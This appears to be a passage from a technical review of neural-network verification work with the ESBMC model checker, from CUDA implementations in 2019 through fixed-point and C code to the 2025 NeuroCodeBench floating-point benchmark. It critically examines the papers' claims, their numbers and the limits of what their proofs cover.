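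Nobody ran the two tools on the same network. Sena and colleagues blame compatibility problems and write that DLV supports only networks trained on standard datasets such as the handwritten digits. That claim seems too strong, because Huang and colleagues trained the network in the two-input example on 5,000 points they had sampled themselves.

### The claim to verify the actual implementation

Sena and colleagues say their method checks a network's actual CUDA implementation, and this is their main reason for accepting the long running times. For the adversarial search, that claim is true only in a limited sense.

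Sena and colleagues write that checkNN "does not check the ANN code but an instance of the ANN". The user supplies weights and biases, and checkNN, a program the researchers wrote, does the calculation. If a company's own CUDA program passed a matrix to cuBLAS in the wrong order, checkNN would not reveal the error, because the verifier would not analyze that program. The paper's command runs the verifier on a file called `verifynn.c`. The name suggests ordinary C, since CUDA files usually end in `.cu`, although the researchers say they implemented checkNN in CUDA.

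In checkNN, the operational models and the sigmoid lookup table replace Nvidia's libraries, so the search does not cover how thousands of GPU threads divide the work. The command that turns off the pointer, array-bounds and division checks also makes the verifier assume that every memory allocation succeeds. These settings make sense in a search for misclassified images, but they exclude the errors that a code verifier is best at finding and that a mathematical model of a network cannot express.

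The logic that the paper names has bit-vectors but no floating-point type, so ESBMC-GPU had to translate the network's floating-point numbers into bit-vectors. Sena and colleagues do not say whether the translation reproduces floating-point rounding exactly or uses a fixed-point approximation. Only an exact translation would be bit-precise for a network that runs in floating point.

One of their two replies to such doubts is the conformance testing of the library models. This testing doesn't help with a user's own code, which checkNN leaves out.

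The other reply is that they confirmed every adversarial case with scripts in MATLAB, a numerical computing program. This is good evidence that the images are misclassified. However, MATLAB calculates with 64-bit numbers by default, and the scripts used neither the operational models nor Nvidia's libraries. An error that also appears in MATLAB comes from the network's weights and is unlikely to depend on CUDA or rounding. A verifier using real arithmetic could probably have found the same images. Running them through the CUDA program on a graphics processor would have tested the implementation more directly.

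Sena and colleagues list the lookup table among the threats to the validity of their results, because its errors could produce a false adversarial case. Sena's later tests on fixed-point vowel networks justified this concern, though the effect was small. A table with steps of 0.1 gave counterexamples in 54 of 75 runs. With steps of 0.01, one of those 54 runs ended in a proof that the network was safe. Table errors could also hide a real adversarial case, which confirming the reported cases in MATLAB cannot detect.

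The last threat they list is that the framework is inflexible. Changing the number of layers may be difficult because they built the verification program around particular cuBLAS and cuDNN calls. A verifier that took the user's own CUDA program as input would not have this problem, since that program would already contain the right layers.

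## From CUDA to fixed-point and C code, and a test in 2025

In 2020 Sena and colleagues returned to the vowel network and extended the method in two ways. They modeled fixed-point arithmetic, which small devices use to save energy, and computed bounds on the program's variables before calling the solver.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point format has a set number of bits for a number's integer part and a set number for its fraction. With six fraction bits, it can store only multiples of 1/64, so a program must round or truncate any value in between.

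Sena and colleagues show the effect on a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and no biases:

$$f(x, y) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 3y) + \text{ReLU}(x + 4y).$$

The requirement is that $f \ge 2.7$ at the input (0.749, 0.498). The result depends on how the program converts the two inputs:

| Arithmetic | x | y | 2x − 3y | x + 4y | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 |
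| Six fraction bits, inputs truncated | 0.734375 | 0.484375 | 0.015625 | 2.671875 | 2.6875 |
| Six fraction bits, inputs rounded to nearest | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Neither sum is negative, so ReLU changes nothing and $f$ equals $3x + y$. Truncation lowers each input by about 0.014, which lowers $f$ by 0.0575. This exceeds the margin of 0.045, so the network violates the requirement. If the program rounds to the nearest multiple instead, the network meets the requirement. (The 2020 paper gives the violating output as 2.6867, which six fraction bits cannot represent.) A proof over the real numbers would not reveal the violation, but a proof about code is also correct only if the model converts numbers the way the device does.

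Sena and colleagues also compared their method with Neurify, a verifier that computes bounds on an idealized network. The test network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 neurons and ten outputs. For one image, they set an upper limit on each output. Neurify reported all ten limits as safe, but four or five failed in each of the four fixed-point formats they tried.

They attribute the difference to fixed-point effects, but the results are hard to interpret. The two smallest formats have only two and four integer bits, so they cannot represent limits such as −18.77 and −36.32, and a "safe" verdict on such a limit means little. The largest format has 16 fraction bits, so its steps are about 0.000015, yet four limits still failed. Errors that small matter only if the outputs were already very close to the limits, and the paper does not give the outputs.

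The group's next paper, *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, avoids the overflow problem by first calculating the largest value any neuron can reach. For the vowel network, that value is 53.9, which needs seven integer bits including the sign.

### Bounds on the variables

Interval analysis starts from the permitted range of each input and computes lower and upper bounds for every later variable. If $x$ and $y$ in the small network lie between 0 and 1, then $2x - 3y$ lies between −3 and 2, and $x + 4y$ lies between 0 and 5. The second ReLU therefore never changes its input, so the verifier can drop it from the formula.

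The bounds can be loose. Adding the two neurons' upper limits, 2 and 5, gives 7 as a bound on $f$, but the true maximum is 5 because the neurons never reach their highest values on the same input. Loose bounds are still safe to add to the program as assume statements, since they exclude no values that can occur.

A wrong bound is more dangerous. In Sena and colleagues' listing for the sigmoid's lookup table, one branch handles every table index of 4,000 or more, but the added assumption requires an index of at least 4,001. Taken literally, this assumption makes the verifier ignore every execution in which a neuron's activation potential lies between 20 and 20.01. The mismatch may be only a printing error. Most of the other assumptions in the listing repeat a condition that the program has just tested, so they give the solver little new information.

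Intervals made the coverage checks on the 200 training images 1.4 to 1.8 times faster, reducing the average from about 25 minutes to 15. These times do not support the order-of-magnitude speed-up claimed in the paper's introduction and conclusion.

Intervals made almost no difference in the search for misclassified images. Sena and colleagues ran 21 searches, each with and without intervals, and 18 finished in each version. Where both versions finished, their times differed by less than 1%. One search finished only with intervals and another only without, so 19 finished at least once, which may be why the paper reports 18 adversarial cases in one place and 19 in another.

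The searches took about 47 hours on average, according to the text. In the results table, those that finished with intervals averaged 50 hours, and the longest took more than five days. The 2019 searches averaged 19 hours, though on a different machine.

These searches used 32 integer bits and 32 fraction bits, a format so fine that rounding hardly matters, so they show little about the coarse formats that motivated the paper. They also model a fixed-point program, which means they are not bit-precise for a CUDA network that runs in floating point.

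### From CUDA to C

In 2021 the group switched from verifying CUDA programs to verifying single-threaded C code, which performs one operation at a time. It left CUDA and other parallel code for future work. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) released the new method as an open-source tool in *QNNVerifier*.

QNNVerifier accepts C code or a model file in a format such as ONNX, Keras or TensorFlow, which it converts to C. The user adds assume and assert statements. Frama-C, an analysis tool for C programs, then computes bounds for each neuron, and QNNVerifier inserts them as further assumptions. QNNVerifier then replaces the chosen arithmetic with fixed-point operations and the activation functions with lookup tables, and finally calls ESBMC.

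This avoids the problems with Nvidia's libraries and with the order of GPU threads, but it changes what a proof covers. If a developer puts the same C program on a microcontroller, the proof covers nearly the same code that runs there. If the network runs on a graphics processor through PyTorch, ESBMC has checked only a translation of it. Song and colleagues call the C code "an abstract model of the ANN implementation".

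The lookup tables are another difference from the deployed code, and the 2021 paper gives a bound on their error. Suppose an activation function changes by at most $\lambda$ times the change in its input, and the table has $N$ evenly spaced entries over an interval of length $L$. Neighboring entries are $L/(N-1)$ apart, so replacing an input with a neighboring entry changes the output by at most $\lambda L/(N-1)$. To keep this error below $\varepsilon$, the table needs

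$$N \ge 1 + \frac{L\lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25. A table covering the interval from −20 to 20, which has length 40, therefore needs 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1,001 entries to keep the error to at most 0.01. Outside that interval, the sigmoid is within about 0.000000002 of 0 or 1.

This bound covers one neuron at a time. The next layer multiplies the errors by its weights and adds them up, and the paper does not bound the total. Finer tables reduce the errors but require much more computation. When the group reduced the step from 0.01 to 0.001, 66 of 156 runs failed to finish, including all 62 that had found a counterexample with the coarser table.

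### What made verification faster

Those 156 runs covered fixed-point versions of the vowel network and of a smaller one that identifies iris species from four flower measurements. The group used the same networks to test which parts of the method mattered.

Simplifying expressions mattered most. ESBMC applies algebraic rules to shorten the formula before passing it to the solver, and without these rules no run finished within 128 GB of memory. The choice of solver also mattered. Yices was up to 100 times faster than Boolector, and Z3 failed on most runs.

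Frama-C's intervals made some safety proofs up to 100 times faster, but they did not help when a counterexample existed. ESBMC's own interval analysis had almost no effect because, according to the 2021 paper, it handles only integer variables. Both findings help explain why the 2020 searches, which used ESBMC's intervals, never ended in a proof.

Incremental SMT solving, which reuses information from one solver query in the next, did not help either. The extra solver calls probably took more time than they saved. The group also appears to have dropped incremental BMC, a separate technique that raises the loop limit, since the command printed in 2021 no longer enables it.

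Another test compared two ways of ordering the additions in a weighted sum. The verdicts were the same apart from one timeout, and the paper concludes that the method is insensitive to how a programmer orders the operations. But the test used fixed-point numbers, for which the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless the program treats overflow specially. The order can affect the result in floating point, which most networks on graphics processors use, so the conclusion does not carry over to them.

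### Fewer bits and different verdicts

The group also checked the same properties at every word length from the minimum up to 32 bits. Most verdicts stopped changing at around 12 to 14 bits. With fewer bits, some changed from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe as the length increased. For one region around the vowel "A", the network was safe with 7 to 13 bits and unsafe with 14. For a region of the same size around "U", it was unsafe with 9 and 11 bits but safe at all other lengths. A safety proof for one format therefore may not hold for another, even a more precise one.

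At six bits, with no bits for the fractional part, every property of the iris network was safe, including some that failed at almost every other word length. This does not necessarily make the six-bit network better, because a network that cannot distinguish nearby inputs gives them all the same label and so passes a robustness test whether or not the label is right.

### The comparison on ACAS Xu

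The largest test in 2021 used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 ReLU networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The group chose the first standard ACAS Xu safety property because other tools time out on it least often. ESBMC and Neurify both verified the property for all 45 networks. Marabou, which combines an SMT solver with a method for linear equations, timed out on 13.

Neurify was faster in most cases when it could use up to 22 processors. When the group restricted Neurify to one processor, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45 networks. This is a large improvement on the 2019 searches, which were slow even on a tiny network.

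However, the tools checked different versions of the networks. ESBMC used a 32-bit fixed-point format with 28 integer bits to avoid overflow, which left four bits for fractions, so every weight had to be a multiple of 1/16. Neurify and Marabou used the original weights. ESBMC's proofs therefore apply to very coarse versions of the networks, and the word-length results for the vowels show that verdicts can change at higher precision. The comparison shows that ESBMC can handle networks of this size, but not that it can do so at the precision an aircraft would probably use.

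### Eight verifiers on floating-point code

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested software verifiers on ordinary 32-bit floating-point code. Cordeiro is a co-author, and the whole team helps develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes.

They begin with a small example of an error that exists only in the code. SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use as a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid:

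$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}.$$

Over the real numbers, a larger input to SoftSign never gives a smaller output, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. SoftSign of 15 is exactly 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.00000286 is 0.93749994. The computer cannot store 1 plus the second input exactly, so it rounds the sum up. The denominator then grows by about 0.0000038 while the numerator grows by only 0.0000029, and the fraction falls.

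A drop of 0.00000006 would rarely change a label by itself, but Manino and colleagues cite other work in which accumulated rounding errors were large enough to invalidate safety proofs for idealized networks. A proof about the code, rather than the idealized network, would rule out this problem.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks in C, to find out whether software verifiers can supply such proofs. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and about half are safe. For the simplest functions, they found the right answers by trying every possible 32-bit input, and they built many of the networks so that the answer was known in advance. For the safe tasks taken from a competition, they had to trust verifiers of idealized networks.

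They ran eight verifiers with the settings each tool's developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition. They limited each task to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. On average, a verifier gave the right answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong answer on 3%. CBMC had the most right answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 right answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

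ESBMC's right answers were mostly on parts of networks:

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved by ESBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 25 |
| Whole networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 38 |
| Networks from a competition for neural network verifiers | 331 | 0 |

The whole networks that ESBMC solved were among the smallest. These results look much worse than those on ACAS Xu, but the conditions were harder. ESBMC had a time limit and far less memory, and it checked floating-point code without Frama-C's intervals or the lookup tables. The test therefore measures ESBMC as an ordinary user would run it, not the full 2021 method.

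On the 180 tasks that call C's mathematical library, Manino and colleagues supplied source code for the functions, much as the 2019 paper had supplied models of Nvidia's libraries. The number of verdicts ESBMC reached fell from 66 to 54 with one library and to 35 with another, probably because it had more code to analyze. But the first library removed almost all of CBMC's wrong answers.

Verifiers that treat a network as an idealized function can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, while the competition networks that ESBMC failed on have only 64 to 512.

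The benchmark also gives a rough measure of how often idealized verifiers are wrong when they report an error. Manino and colleagues took 208 properties for which such verifiers had found a counterexample, translated the networks into C and ran the counterexamples. The C program made the same error in 206 cases. There was no equally simple check for the properties that the verifiers had declared safe.

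### ESBMC since 2018

Manino and colleagues also ran the versions of ESBMC entered in SV-COMP from 2018 to 2026. Progress was uneven. The 2022 and 2023 versions declared many more tasks safe, but a large share of these verdicts were wrong, and the 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers. The cause was a bug in k-induction, a technique for proving that a property holds for any number of loop passes. The developers discovered it only after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. (The command in the 2021 paper does not request k-induction, so the bug probably did not affect those results.)

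The 2024 version gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones, the 2025 version gave 231 right and 10 wrong, and the 2026 version gave 114 right and none wrong. The latest version is therefore reliable on these tasks but solves only one in eight. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of SV-COMP since the 2026 edition, so developers have a regular reason to test their tools on neural network code.

Dantas and colleagues report that ESBMC now passes floating-point operations directly to solvers with built-in support for them, where available, which is faster than translating every operation into individual bits. ESBMC no longer has to choose between that translation and a fixed-point approximation, which matters for the 2019 approach.

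ESBMC's support for CUDA has received less attention. Dantas and colleagues date the CUDA front end to 2014. They have separate sections on the work on C++, Solidity, Python, Rust, Kotlin and a secure form of C, but none on CUDA. They do not mention neural networks in their history of ESBMC's major releases.
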